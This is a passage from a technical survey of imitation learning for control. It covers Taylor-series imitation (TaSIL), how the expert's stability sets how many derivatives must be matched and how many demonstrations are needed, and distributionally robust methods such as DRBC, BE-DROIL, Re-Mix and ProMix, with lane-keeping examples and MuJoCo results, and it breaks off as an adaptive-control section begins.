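TaSIL's loss uses a Taylor expansion of the two policies and contains no model of the machine, though Gahlawat and colleagues describe the expansion as one of the dynamics. The dynamics matter only through $\gamma$, which determines how many derivatives it is enough to match.

### How many derivatives the expert's stability requires

As the tube narrows, the remainder of the expansion shrinks like $g^{p+1}$, and the tolerated error $\gamma^{-1}(g)$ shrinks at a rate set by the expert's gain. The argument works if the remainder shrinks faster. Pfrommer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of expert and use $r$ for both, with opposite meanings.

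For a strongly robust expert, $\gamma(s)$ is at most of order $s^{1+r}$ for small $s$, where $r>0$ and a larger $r$ means a more robust expert. The tolerated error is of order $g^{1/(1+r)}$, which is much larger than $g$ when $g$ is small. Behavior cloning, which matches only the expert's actions, is therefore enough.

For a weaker expert, $\gamma(s)$ is at most of order $s^{1/r}$, with $r\ge1$, and a larger $r$ means a less robust expert. The tolerated error is of order $g^r$, so training must match derivatives up to an order $p$ with $p+1>r$. A linear gain corresponds to $r=1$, so training must match first derivatives.

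An example of $r=3$ is a driver who corrects by the cube of the offset, $u=-x^3$, and so barely reacts to small offsets. A constant error of 0.02 m per step then pushes the car to $0.02^{1/3}\approx 0.27$ m from the lane center, and a tenfold reduction in the error only about halves this drift. The first and second derivatives of $u$ are zero at the lane center, so the driver's correction first appears in the third derivative.

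Strong robustness is unusual. If the controls act directly on the machine, a single nudge of size $s$ moves the state by an amount proportional to $s$ at the next step, so $\gamma(s)$ cannot shrink faster than $s$. For it to shrink faster, small control errors would need to have almost no effect, as with a steering wheel that has play around the center. An ordinary car with a good driver is in the linear case at best.

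### How many demonstrations

Pfrommer and colleagues also bound the number of demonstrations needed for an imitation gap of at most $g$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\delta}\Big(\frac1g\Big)^{1/(1+r)}\ \text{(strongly robust)},\qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\delta}\Big(\frac1g\Big)^{r}\ \text{(weaker)}$$

with $r$ defined as above in each case.

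| Expert's gain for small $s$ | $r$ | Derivatives to match | Demonstrations for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s^2$ | 1 (strongly robust) | none | 3.2 times as many |
| $s$ | 1 (weaker) | first | 10 times |
| $s^{1/2}$ | 2 (weaker) | first and second | 100 times |
| $s^{1/3}$ | 3 (weaker) | first to third | 1,000 times |

The failure probability $\delta$ covers both an unlucky set of demonstrations and an unlucky new starting state. The proof bounds the average loss, then applies Markov's inequality to get a bound for a single run, so $\delta$ appears as a plain factor. Going from 90% to 99% confidence takes ten times as many demonstrations. That is a demanding requirement for a safety case, where the acceptable failure probability might be far below 1%.

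These formulas describe how the requirements scale but can't be used to calculate an actual number. The theorem also gives no guarantee below a minimum number of demonstrations, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the policy. The first experiment below trained a network with roughly 9,700 parameters on 20 demonstrations, probably far fewer than the theorem would require.

The guarantee also assumes the realizable setting, in which some policy in the chosen class reproduces the expert's actions and derivatives almost perfectly on any set of demonstrations. Without this assumption, the average loss approaches that of the best policy in the class at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If that policy's derivatives differ from the expert's by more than the stability condition allows, more data will not help.

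### Experiments

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the predicted thresholds on an artificial system whose gain they could set. Its state and input each have ten dimensions, and it evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + 0.05\,\gamma(\lVert e_t\rVert)\,\frac{e_t}{\lVert e_t\rVert},\qquad e_t = h(x_t)+u_t$$

where $h$ is a randomly initialized neural network. The expert plays $u=-h(x)$, which cancels the second term, so the state shrinks by 5% per step. An imitator that misjudges $h$ leaves an error $e_t$, and the system pushes the state in that direction by an amount that depends on $\gamma$. The gain was $\gamma(s)=5s^\nu$, with exponents $\nu$ from 0.05 to 3. For each exponent they trained policies with $p=0$, 1 and 2 on 20 demonstrations of 100 steps, and averaged the results over 50 test runs and ten random seeds.

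The theory guarantees a small gap for exponents above 1 when the policy is trained on actions alone, above 1/2 when first derivatives are added, and above 1/3 when second derivatives are added too. Performance deteriorated markedly around these values, and policies trained on higher derivatives kept a smaller gap for less robust experts. This is good evidence for the link between stability and derivative order, although the system was designed to have exactly the gain that the theorem uses.

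The second set of experiments used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Pfrommer and colleagues tested behavior cloning, DAgger and DART with their usual loss and with the first-order TaSIL loss, using runs of 300 steps and five random seeds.

| Robot | State dimensions | Control inputs | Entries in the expert's Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
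| Two-legged walker | 17 | 6 | 102 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 102 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 888 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 6,392 |

The published reward curves show that the added loss clearly improved all three algorithms on the difficult tasks, especially with few demonstrations. Behavior cloning with the TaSIL loss nearly matched or beat plain DAgger and plain DART on every robot, using only data from the expert's own runs. On a simple swimming task with a very robust expert, every method except plain DAgger came close to the expert's reward, however few demonstrations it had. Plain DAgger did worse because its early policies led it to poor states.

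Comparing the methods by number of demonstrations favors TaSIL, because it uses more information from each one. For each recorded state of the humanoid, cloning uses 17 numbers from the expert, and TaSIL uses those plus 6,392 derivatives. When the expert is a neural network, automatic differentiation provides the derivatives with little computation.

The experiments also break the theorem's smoothness and realizability assumptions. The experts use ReLU units, so their derivatives jump at certain states, and the imitators use smooth units, which cannot reproduce those jumps exactly. The method still worked, which suggests that meeting the assumptions exactly matters more for the proof than for performance on these tasks. But the curves are weaker evidence that the imitation gap is small, because they show reward, which can stay high while the gap grows.

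### Experts that can supply derivatives

If the expert's derivatives aren't available, the learner can estimate them from finite differences by querying the expert at slightly shifted states. Pfrommer and colleagues tried this with 1, 5, 10 or 50 random shifts of size 0.01 per recorded state. For the walker and the half-cheetah, a single shift worked as well as the full Jacobian, so two expert queries per state were enough. The ant and the humanoid, which have larger state spaces, benefited from more shifts. The theorems still hold with approximate derivatives, under correspondingly tighter conditions.

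A natural source of exact derivatives is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeatedly solves an optimization problem over a short future horizon and applies the first action of the solution. This is often too slow to run on board, so engineers train a network to imitate it. The solution $z$ satisfies a set of optimality equations $C(z,x)=0$ that depend on the current state $x$. Differentiating them gives a linear system for the sensitivity of the solution to the state:

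$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}$$

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, added these sensitivities to the training loss for a controller that swings up and balances a pendulum. They trained two small networks on the same 350 states:

| | Actions only | Actions and derivatives |
|---|---|---|
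| Largest torque error at the training states | 3.23 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz constant (largest slope) of the network | 384 | 208 |
| Largest torque difference from the MPC during the swing-up | 2.98 | 0.65 |
| Constraint violations during the swing-up | 46.5% | 39.6% |

The second network's loss also penalized large weights, which lowers the slope by itself, so matching the derivatives may not explain all of the improvement. Both networks still violated the constraints often, so matching a safe expert more closely was not enough to make the copy safe.

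Their theory also shows that matching derivatives reduces the number of training points needed. Bounding the network's error everywhere from its action errors alone requires points so close together that neither the network's policy nor the expert's can change much between them. Halving the spacing takes about four times as many points for the pendulum's two state variables, but $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, times as many for the walker's 17. TaSIL, which matches derivatives, avoids such a grid because it requires accuracy only near the expert's path.

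An MPC expert's control law usually has a kink where a constraint becomes active, such as when the steering reaches its limit, and its derivative jumps there. Zhang and colleagues name MPC as an application where their smoothness assumption does not strictly hold. *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents a solver that returns sensitivities for general nonlinear problems and can smooth the optimality conditions. Smoothing removes the jumps, but the learner then gets the derivatives of a slightly different expert.

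### Human drivers and camera images

A human driver's Jacobian can't be read out directly. Estimating it by finite differences would require the driver's steering in the recorded state and again with the car shifted slightly and everything else unchanged. This is possible in a driving simulator, but people are inconsistent. Suppose the lane driver's corrections in the same state vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. Shifting the car by 0.1 m changes the intended correction by only 0.01 m. The slope estimated from one pair of readings then has a standard error of 0.28, nearly three times the slope itself. Reducing the error to the 0.025 that the theorem requires would take about 130 pairs. Larger shifts reduce the noise in the estimate but measure the slope less locally. A human also reacts to what happened a second ago, so the steering isn't strictly a function of the current state.

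Camera input adds another difficulty. The theory treats the policy's input as the physical state, and Pfrommer and colleagues leave learning from pixels to future work. Even the kart game's small image has 475 pixels, and most changes to individual pixels don't correspond to anything that could happen on a track. The useful derivatives are along the few directions in which the car can move, such as offset and heading. Measuring them would require rendering the view from a shifted position and asking the expert to steer from there.

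NVIDIA's use of side cameras comes close to matching the expert's derivatives. The shifted view and its corrective label together amount to a finite difference in the direction of the offset. But the label came from a geometric rule, so the engineers chose the slope the network learned. A stability analysis could then use that rule in place of the human's unknown reactions, but its certificate would be relative to an expert defined partly by the human's driving and partly by the rule.

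Standard practice is not to record the expert's derivatives. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes behavior cloning as learning from pairs of observations and actions, and attributes its failures to data coverage, training choices and distribution shift in deployment.

### Derivatives and the lower bounds

The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to learners that see only states and actions, so they don't contradict TaSIL's guarantee. In their hard example, the learner has to compromise between two possible systems because the demonstrations rarely show which one it is controlling. The expert's Jacobian at a single recorded state would give the learner the correct feedback. For such systems, derivatives supply information that no number of ordinary demonstrations from the same expert can replace.

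Zhang and colleagues, who include three of the four TaSIL authors, call access to the expert's derivatives an "exceedingly strong" requirement. Their remedy of adding noise to the expert's commands, described in the previous section, supplies much of the same information. For noise of level $\sigma$, they prove that in directions the noise excites strongly, the mean squared derivative error is at most on the order of the mean squared action error divided by $\sigma^2$, plus a term that shrinks with $\sigma^2$.

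In the lane example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m per step makes the human's car wander with a standard deviation of about 0.11 m. On those recordings, the policy with slope +0.1 has a typical action error of 0.030 m, while the policy with the human's slope stays at 0.020 m, so plain supervised learning can now distinguish them. TaSIL penalizes slope errors equally in all directions, including those in which the machine already damps errors, whereas noise concentrates the training signal where errors would grow. The drawback is that an expert must drive a car that swerves slightly. This may be easier to arrange than obtaining a Jacobian, but it still takes more than recording normal driving.

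### Stability from other sources

TaSIL grew out of earlier work by Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, which tried to impose stability directly. They restricted the learner to incrementally stable policies and showed that the number of demonstrations needed then depends on how stable the expert is. Pfrommer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, point out that this constraint is hard to enforce and that the earlier implementation had to rely on heuristics. TaSIL instead matches the expert's derivatives, which lets the learned policy inherit the expert's stability.

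*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) assumes a procedure that supplies stabilizing feedback controllers around each demonstration, so the demonstrator doesn't have to show how to correct deviations. For a car with a known nominal model, a human could provide the path, and a conventional control design could provide the response to deviations. The learner would then not need the derivatives of the human's steering, but the guarantee depends on the supplied controllers being stable.

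The layered designs now used for certification in this field still include TaSIL. Gahlawat and colleagues use it against policy-induced shift and leave the rest to a low-level controller. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan extend its loss to a worst-case version, which a later section covers. They treat the expert's Jacobian as "available by assumption" and use it to extrapolate the expert's actions to states off the recorded path. This assumption is reasonable for a drone that imitates a computed controller, but it would be the first thing to question in a certificate for a car that imitates a person.

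Even if the learned policy matches the expert's derivatives perfectly, the guarantee holds only for the system and the distribution of starting states used in the demonstrations. The gain $\gamma$ describes how the expert controls the nominal car. Uncertainty-induced shift can change that gain or add nudges that the loss never measured.

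## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust training aims to prepare a policy for a loaded car, a gusty day or a mix of roads unlike the one in the recordings. It chooses the policy whose imitation loss is smallest under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[\ell_\pi(s)]$$

Here $\ell_\pi(s)$ is the imitation loss in state $s$, such as the squared difference between the policy's steering and the human's, and $\mathcal P$ is the ambiguity set. This minimax problem is a game in which an imaginary adversary sees the policy and picks the least favorable distribution from $\mathcal P$. If $\mathcal P$ contains only the distribution of the demonstrations, the problem reduces to behavior cloning.

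### Five driving conditions

Suppose a car drives in five equally common conditions, and policy A has a loss of 0.6 on icy roads and 0.1 in each of the other four. Its average loss is 0.2. If the adversary can at most double the weight of any condition, it raises icy roads from 20% to 40% of driving, and the average loss becomes $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.3$. If the adversary can put all the weight on icy roads, the loss is 0.6.

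These figures are all values of CVaR. Allowing each weight to grow by a factor of at most $1/\varepsilon$ gives the average loss over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, so the limit of doubling corresponds to the worst half and a factor of five to the worst fifth. Policy B, which has a loss of 0.25 in every condition, is there for comparison:

| | Average | No weight more than doubled | Worst fifth |
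|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Behavior cloning selects A, and both kinds of worst-case training select B. The designer's choice of set therefore determines which policy training produces, even though the data are the same.

### Replacing the adversary with weights or perturbed data

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, while the learner has samples from only one. Duality turns it into a minimization over one or two numbers. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, derive the version for a total variation ball of radius $\rho$. The worst-case loss is the smallest value, over all numbers $\lambda$, of

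$$\lambda + \mathbb{E}\,[(\ell_\pi(s)-\lambda)_+] + \rho\,\big(\max_s \ell_\pi(s)-\lambda\big)_+$$

where both the expectation and the maximum run over the recorded states. In the example, doubling the weight of ice moves 20% of the probability, so $\rho=0.2$. At $\lambda=0.1$ each of the three terms equals 0.1, which gives 0.3 again. Other values of $\lambda$ give more, such as 0.32 at $\lambda=0$ and 0.36 at $\lambda=0.2$. The learner can compute all of this from the demonstrations, without any data from ice-heavy driving.

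Total variation belongs to a family called f-divergences. If $w$ is the ratio of a new probability to the original one, an f-divergence is the average of $f(w)$ under the original distribution, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Total variation uses $\tfrac12|w-1|$, the KL divergence $w\log w$, and the $\chi^2$ divergence, in one common scaling, $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. When $f$ is smooth and strictly convex, the adversary's best weights have a closed form:

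$$w(s)=\max\Big(0,\ (f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{\ell_\pi(s)-\eta}{\tau}\Big)\Big)$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized, and $\eta$ makes the weights average to one. For $\chi^2$, the weight is $w=1+(\ell-\eta)/\tau$, cut off at zero. With $\tau=0.4$ and $\eta=0.2$, the four easy conditions get a weight of 0.75 and ice gets 2. The reweighted distribution is at a distance of 0.2 from the original in total variation, 0.105 in KL divergence and 0.125 in $\chi^2$, so a radius is meaningful only for a specified measure. Training alternates between updating the weights and running weighted behavior cloning.

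With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves data points as well as reweighting them. For order 1 the worst-case loss is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\Big[\max_s\big(\ell_\pi(s)-\lambda\,d(s,\hat s)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $\hat s$ is a recorded state. For each recorded state, the algorithm looks for another one where the loss has risen by more than the price $\lambda$ of getting there. If the loss grows linearly with distance at rate $L$, the worst case is the average plus $L\rho$.

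In the lane example, all candidate policies have the same 0.02 m error on every recorded state, so reweighting those states cannot distinguish the policies, but a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 m can. The policy with slope +0.1 differs from the human by $0.02+0.2x$ at an offset $x$ to one side, so its worst-case error rises to 0.04 m, while the policy with the human's slope stays at 0.02 m. However, the learner needs the expert's actions at offsets nobody recorded. The Wasserstein version of TaSIL by Aboudonia and Hovakimyan gets these from the expert's Jacobian.

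### An adversary who controls the demonstrator

Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in a paper that shares the title *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* with the later one by Gahlawat and colleagues, were concerned with noisy demonstrations. A recorded driver doesn't always drive as well as they could, and a learner that trusts every recorded action copies the lapses too. Their learner trusts only the averages of chosen features, such as speed, lane and distance to the nearest car. The ambiguity set contains every demonstrator policy $\check\pi$ that reproduces those averages:

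$$\mathbb{E}_{\check\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\tilde\mu$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features, $\tilde\mu$ contains their totals in the demonstrations, and $\gamma$ makes later steps count less. Very different drivers can share these averages, and the learner has to do acceptably against all of them.

With a logarithmic loss, solving this game gives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that infers a reward function from demonstrations and assigns each trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. The game can also be played with other losses. In a grid navigation test, a loss based on the distance between positions led to fewer wrong actions than one that counted every mismatch equally.

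An earlier algorithm for the game searched over mixtures of deterministic policies, of which there are $|A|^{|S|T}$ for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps. Bashiri and colleagues instead use the probability of each state and action at each time as variables, which makes the problem convex and requires only $|S||A|T$ variables. For 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, 200 variables replace about $10^{30}$ policies. Training time fell from 30 seconds to 1.6 on the smallest grid and from 4,970 to 881 on the largest, with nearly the same final cost.

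They also tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where the car could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The demonstrations came from a deliberately noisy policy. The robust method did very well on the original highway and on four randomly generated ones, while two of the three older methods got worse with more examples because they fitted the noise as if it were intended behavior. An optimal planner computed each driving policy from the reward function that the method had inferred, so the comparison supports the inferred reward more directly than the robust policy itself. The robust method also needs a known transition model and a small, discrete set of states, which rules out steering from a camera.

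### An adversary who controls the dynamics

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions and the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model $T$ with a set of models around a nominal one, $T^o$. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, applied this idea to cloning in a method known as DRBC. The set allows every next-state distribution to differ from the nominal one by up to $\rho'$ in total variation:

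$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T^o(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho'\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The policy minimizes the imitation loss over the states the *expert* would visit under the worst model in the set. This covers uncertainty-induced shift but not policy-induced shift, since the learned policy's own errors don't affect the state distribution. The loss also measures how closely the policy copies the expert, not whether it succeeds at the task. A policy with zero worst-case loss would still steer a heavily loaded car into a ditch if the human expert's usual steering would do so.

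*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee et al., 2024) uses similar mathematics for a different problem, in which the data set over- or underrepresents some states but the dynamics stay fixed.

Small changes in the dynamics accumulate over a run. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, prove that if each transition changes by at most $\rho'$, the discounted distribution of visited transitions changes by at most

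$$\rho=\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma}$$

in total variation. With the common choice $\gamma=0.99$, a change of 0.002 per transition allows a shift of 0.2 overall. At 0.01 per transition the bound reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take, and so excludes nothing.

DRBC lets the adversary choose any distribution within the radius, including ones that no dynamics could produce. For example, the adversary could place the car at the far end of a bend it never entered. BE-DROIL, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, rules out such distributions with a balance equation. Zhu and colleagues describe such an equation as a conservation law for probability, under which any probability arriving in a state comes either from the start of a run or from another state.

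To write this without the unknown model $T$, BE-DROIL works with $d(s,a,s')$, the discounted frequency of each complete transition from state to action to next state. The balance equation is then a linear constraint on $d$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Introduce a function $Q(s,a)$ as the multiplier for the balance equation. It acts as an estimate of the worst-case imitation loss still to come after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
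2. For each recorded transition, compute $e=\ell_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$, where $a'$ is the expert's action in $s'$. This number is large if the policy copies badly now, or if the transition leads somewhere worse than expected.
3. Give the transition the weight $w=\max(0,(f')^{-1}(e/\tau))$.
4. Update $Q$ and $\tau$, run a step of weighted cloning, and repeat.

Suppose a gust sometimes pushes the car toward the shoulder, where the network steers poorly. DRBC can give more weight to the shoulder states. BE-DROIL also gives more weight to the transitions that lead there, as if the wind had changed. Both methods work offline, using only recordings from one environment.

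Research on inverse reinforcement learning also covers cases where the learner's machine differs from the expert's. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) bound the resulting performance loss by the distance between the two transition models.

### Tests with changed physics

Agrawal and colleagues compared BE-DROIL with DRBC and plain cloning on four simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo. They trained on 2,000 to 8,000 expert samples per robot, then changed gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or actuator range. They report the average return (total reward per run) over 100 runs. Plain cloning's return fell quickly on the one-legged hopper, the ant and the two-legged walker, while DRBC's declined more steadily and BE-DROIL kept the most. On the ant, BE-DROIL's return stayed nearly constant across the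 tested range.

On the half-cheetah, BE-DROIL was best when the back joint became stiffer but lost return faster than DRBC as damping and friction grew. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to tuning. DRBC used a separate radius for each robot, from 0.2 for the hopper to 0.6 for the ant, whereas BE-DROIL kept the settings found on the ant. If the radius matters this much, an engineer with data from only one environment cannot tell from the demonstrations which radius will suit the changed environment.

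The 2026 study applies the same mathematics to behavior foundation models. Such a model learns from exploratory data, without a particular task, and afterwards produces many behaviors. A vector $z$, here of 50 numbers, selects one of them. To imitate an expert, the learner looks for the $z$ whose policy best matches a few demonstrations. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar made only this last step robust. Their RBFM-Light uses the total variation formula given above, and RBFM-Heavy adds the balance equation. The learner saw four expert runs per task, all under normal physics, and the tests then changed one physical property at a time:

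| Robot | Property changed | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | Gravity | +35% |
| | Mass of every body part | +100% |
| | Friction in each joint | from 0 to 30 Nm |
| Four-legged robot | Sideways pull of gravity | 7.5 m/s², a tilt of 37° |
| | Time the ground takes to push back | from 0.01 to 0.25 s |
| | Range of motor commands | from ±1.0 to ±0.3 |
| Cheetah | Motor strength | −30% |
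| | Friction in each joint | from 0 to 25 Nm |
| | Range of joint movement | 60% of normal |

In most settings RBFM-Heavy had the highest return, followed by RBFM-Light and then the ordinary version, and the gap widened as the changes grew. At moderate levels of joint friction on the cheetah, the ordinary version's return fell almost to zero, while RBFM-Heavy still ran. All methods failed once the four-legged robot's command range had shrunk far enough, because no choice of $z$ can make up for missing force. For similar reasons, the study left out some harsher settings, such as a 40% loss of motor strength on the cheetah, so the results describe the range in which the robots could still move.

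The robust step took 5 minutes for RBFM-Light and 10 for RBFM-Heavy, against more than five hours for DRBC and six for BE-DROIL. Pretraining took another 14 hours, so the foundation models take less total time from the third task onward. On the walker with added mass, they also got much higher rewards than DRBC and BE-DROIL at small and moderate changes. Part of this advantage may come from the setup. A pretrained foundation model also generated the expert runs, so the expert was probably easier to reproduce for methods that search within such a model than for a network trained from scratch on four runs.

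None of these experiments tests the guarantee. The simulator is deterministic, so changing the mass or gravity sends the robot to a slightly different next state after practically every action. However slight the difference, the total variation distance between the original and changed transitions is 1, the maximum. The radius of 0.8 used for RBFM-Heavy, with $\gamma=0.99$, covers a distance of only up to 0.008 per transition. The bound therefore doesn't explain the improved returns, which are an empirical finding about this way of training.

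### An adversary who controls the data mixture

Robot learning increasingly pools data from many laboratories, robots and scenes. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) treats each source as a domain and lets the adversary choose the mixture. The ambiguity set contains every weighting of the domains, so the worst mixture puts all the weight on the domain with the highest loss. In the five-condition example, that domain is ice, with a loss of 0.6.

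Applied directly, this objective favors domains that nobody can learn. Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, give an example with two domains. In domain A the demonstrations are so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90, and the current policy is already there. In domain B the current policy has a loss of 0.60, although 0.20 is possible. The adversary puts all the weight on A, where training achieves nothing. Re-Mix therefore subtracts the loss of a reference policy trained earlier on the ordinary mixture:

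$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i\alpha_i\big(\ell_i(\pi)-\ell_i(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ and the weights sum to one. If the reference policy has losses of 0.90 and 0.50 in the two domains, the excess is 0 for A and 0.10 for B, and all the weight goes to B.

During training, the algorithm multiplies each weight by an exponential of the domain's excess loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a step on the weighted loss. At the end it keeps only the average weights, and a new policy trains on the reweighted data in the usual way. The losses must be comparable between robots that move at different speeds or use different units. In a test with one real domain and one whose actions were pure noise, poor scaling gave the noise 94% of the weight. Scaling each domain's actions to the same mean and variance reduced this to 16%.

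Hejna and colleagues applied Re-Mix to 11 data sets containing 350,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting policies on two real robot arms. Its weights outperformed sampling in proportion to data set size by 38% on average, and weights chosen by human experts by 32%. Re-Mix cut the share of a large data set that robots had collected autonomously from 25% to 12%, and raised the share of a small one called Toto from 3% to 16%. Toto contains pouring motions that probably helped with one of the test tasks, but Re-Mix may have favored it merely because its actions have an unusual distribution. Hejna and colleagues list this tendency as a weakness of the method.

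The choice of mixture greatly affected performance when the team kept only a quarter of the data, chosen according to the weights. Over four tasks with ten trials each, policies trained with Re-Mix succeeded in 82.5% of trials, compared with 52.5% for the experts' weights and 37.5% for proportional sampling.

ProMix finds the domain weights with a small network of 15 million trainable parameters and then uses them to train policies with up to 7 billion, which cuts the search from 192 GPU-hours to 11. On 9,500 real-world episodes, it raised the average success rate from 68.4% with equal weights to 76.2%, and the rate in the worst domain from 51.4% to 68.5%. Removing the reference model lowered the average by 3.8 points and the worst-domain rate by 14.3. The objective also includes an entropy term that rewards spreading the weights, which otherwise collapse onto a few noisy domains.

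Subtracting a reference loss makes sense for building a capable general policy, but it makes the worst case the condition with the largest excess loss rather than the largest loss. If the reference policy also has a loss of 0.6 on ice, the excess is zero and ice gets no extra weight. Re-Mix and ProMix therefore help prevent training from neglecting a condition that the network could learn, but they offer no protection when a condition is too hard for it, which a safety engineer would want to know about first.

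### The cost in average performance

Worst-case training somewhat reduces performance in ordinary conditions, as the comparison of policies A and B shows. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar measured this by varying RBFM-Heavy's radius from 0.2 to 1.0 on a jumping task. Small radii gave slightly higher returns on normal ground, but those returns dropped sharply as the ground became softer, while returns with large radii declined more slowly. They chose 0.8 as the best compromise, relying on tests with softened ground that a purely offline learner would not have.

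Javed and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead optimize a blend of expected performance and risk over uncertain reward functions. The same idea can be applied to the five conditions. If the objective is the average plus a fraction $\beta$ of the gap between the average and the worst fifth, policy A scores $0.2+0.4\beta$ and policy B scores 0.25, so B wins once $\beta$ exceeds one eighth. This makes the trade-off explicit, though someone still has to choose $\beta$. Re-Mix avoids some of the loss in average performance because it never trains the final policy on the worst-case objective, but it also gives up any worst-case guarantee for that policy.

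### A different car at every position

DRBC and BE-DROIL limit the dynamics separately for each state and action, so the adversary can make the car heavy left of center and light right of center, or remove grip only when the driver steers right. A real car has one mass at a time. If the mass can take two values, there are two possible cars, but an adversary that chooses the mass separately at each of 100 positions has $2^{100}$ options. A policy that guards against all of them is more cautious than it needs to be.

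Researchers accept this because separate limits make robust Markov decision processes solvable step by step, and because any bound proved for the larger set also holds for the real car. BE-DROIL's balance equation removes distributions that no dynamics could produce, but it doesn't tie the dynamics in one state to those in another. Its single overall radius even lets the adversary concentrate the whole change on a few transitions. Domain randomization, which trains in a simulator with a randomly drawn mass or friction for each run, keeps the car's dynamics consistent across states, but it needs an accurate simulator, whereas the offline methods need only recordings.

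### Situations missing from the data

Reweighting the recordings cannot add events that are missing from them. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) call this the main weakness of f-divergence sets.

In a deterministic simulator, each state and action has exactly one successor. BE-DROIL's adversary can't change that successor by reweighting, so the balance equation fixes how often every state occurs. If the problem is solved exactly, the adversary can choose only the nominal distribution, and BE-DROIL becomes ordinary cloning. Its gains in MuJoCo must come from something else. One possibility is that the practical algorithm treats every recorded state as a possible starting state, which alters the balance equation. Another is that its policy network and training settings differed from those of the baselines.

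Wasserstein sets include new situations, but Wen and Yang point out that they are hard to optimize over with deep networks, and that the usual approximations admit unrealistic data and make the policy too cautious. They propose a set of generative models, which are networks that produce new samples resembling the data. The adversary may change a model's parameters as long as the model still reproduces the original data well enough. This limits the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the data rather than under the new distribution. In the lane example, the divergence from a deployment with 10% of cases at 1 m is infinite in the usual direction and $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.105$ in this one. The divergence would be the same at 3 m, so the generative model alone must determine which offsets are plausible. Wen and Yang tested this on forecasting and image classification, not on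 control.

Collecting better data is a more direct remedy. Demonstrations recorded with injected noise, as in DART, contain offsets and recoveries, and a reweighting method can then give these more weight. The adversary is still limited to offsets no larger than the largest one recorded.

### Networks that fit everything

If a network reproduces every recorded action exactly, its loss is zero in all five conditions and under any reweighting of them, so the worst-case and average objectives have the same solutions. Hejna and colleagues saw something close to this on Bridge, a set of 50,000 demonstrations in 32 scenes. When they trained on all the data, Re-Mix weights and proportional sampling performed about equally well, probably because the policy could fit every scene.

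Overfitting also distorts the weights. When the reference policy has almost memorized its training data, its loss is near zero everywhere, so subtracting it no longer separates hard domains from neglected ones. Hejna and colleagues therefore stop training the reference early, at the last point where its loss on held-out demonstrations still agrees with its training loss in every domain. Using a reference from 50,000 steps later lowered the success rate by more than 15% on average.

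On Bridge, too, the weights mattered once the team cut the data to a quarter, because the weights then determined which demonstrations the policy was trained on. Similarly, engineers can use a high worst-case loss on held-out drives to decide which roads to record next. A driving network large enough to memorize its recordings gains little from reweighting them and needs new or perturbed situations instead.

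## An adaptive controller that bounds the gap between model and reality

Robust training does not limit how far the real car strays from the modeled one during a drive. L1 distributionally robust adaptive control (L1-DRAC) limits this gap with a second controller that runs underneath the policy. It compares the car's motion with the nominal model's prediction many times a second, attributes the difference to the unknown terms, and adds a correction that cancels most of it. In the L1-DRAC paper, Gahlawat and colleagues prove that this keeps the distribution of the true state within a precomputed Wasserstein distance of the nominal one.

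### Predict, estimate, filter

Suppose the lane-keeping policy steers back toward the center at 1 m/s for each meter of offset, which is about what the driver who corrects a tenth of the offset ten times a second does. The nominal car then follows $dx/dt=-x$. On the road, a side wind pushes the car at an unknown speed $\Lambda$, and the adaptive controller adds a sideways correction $u$:

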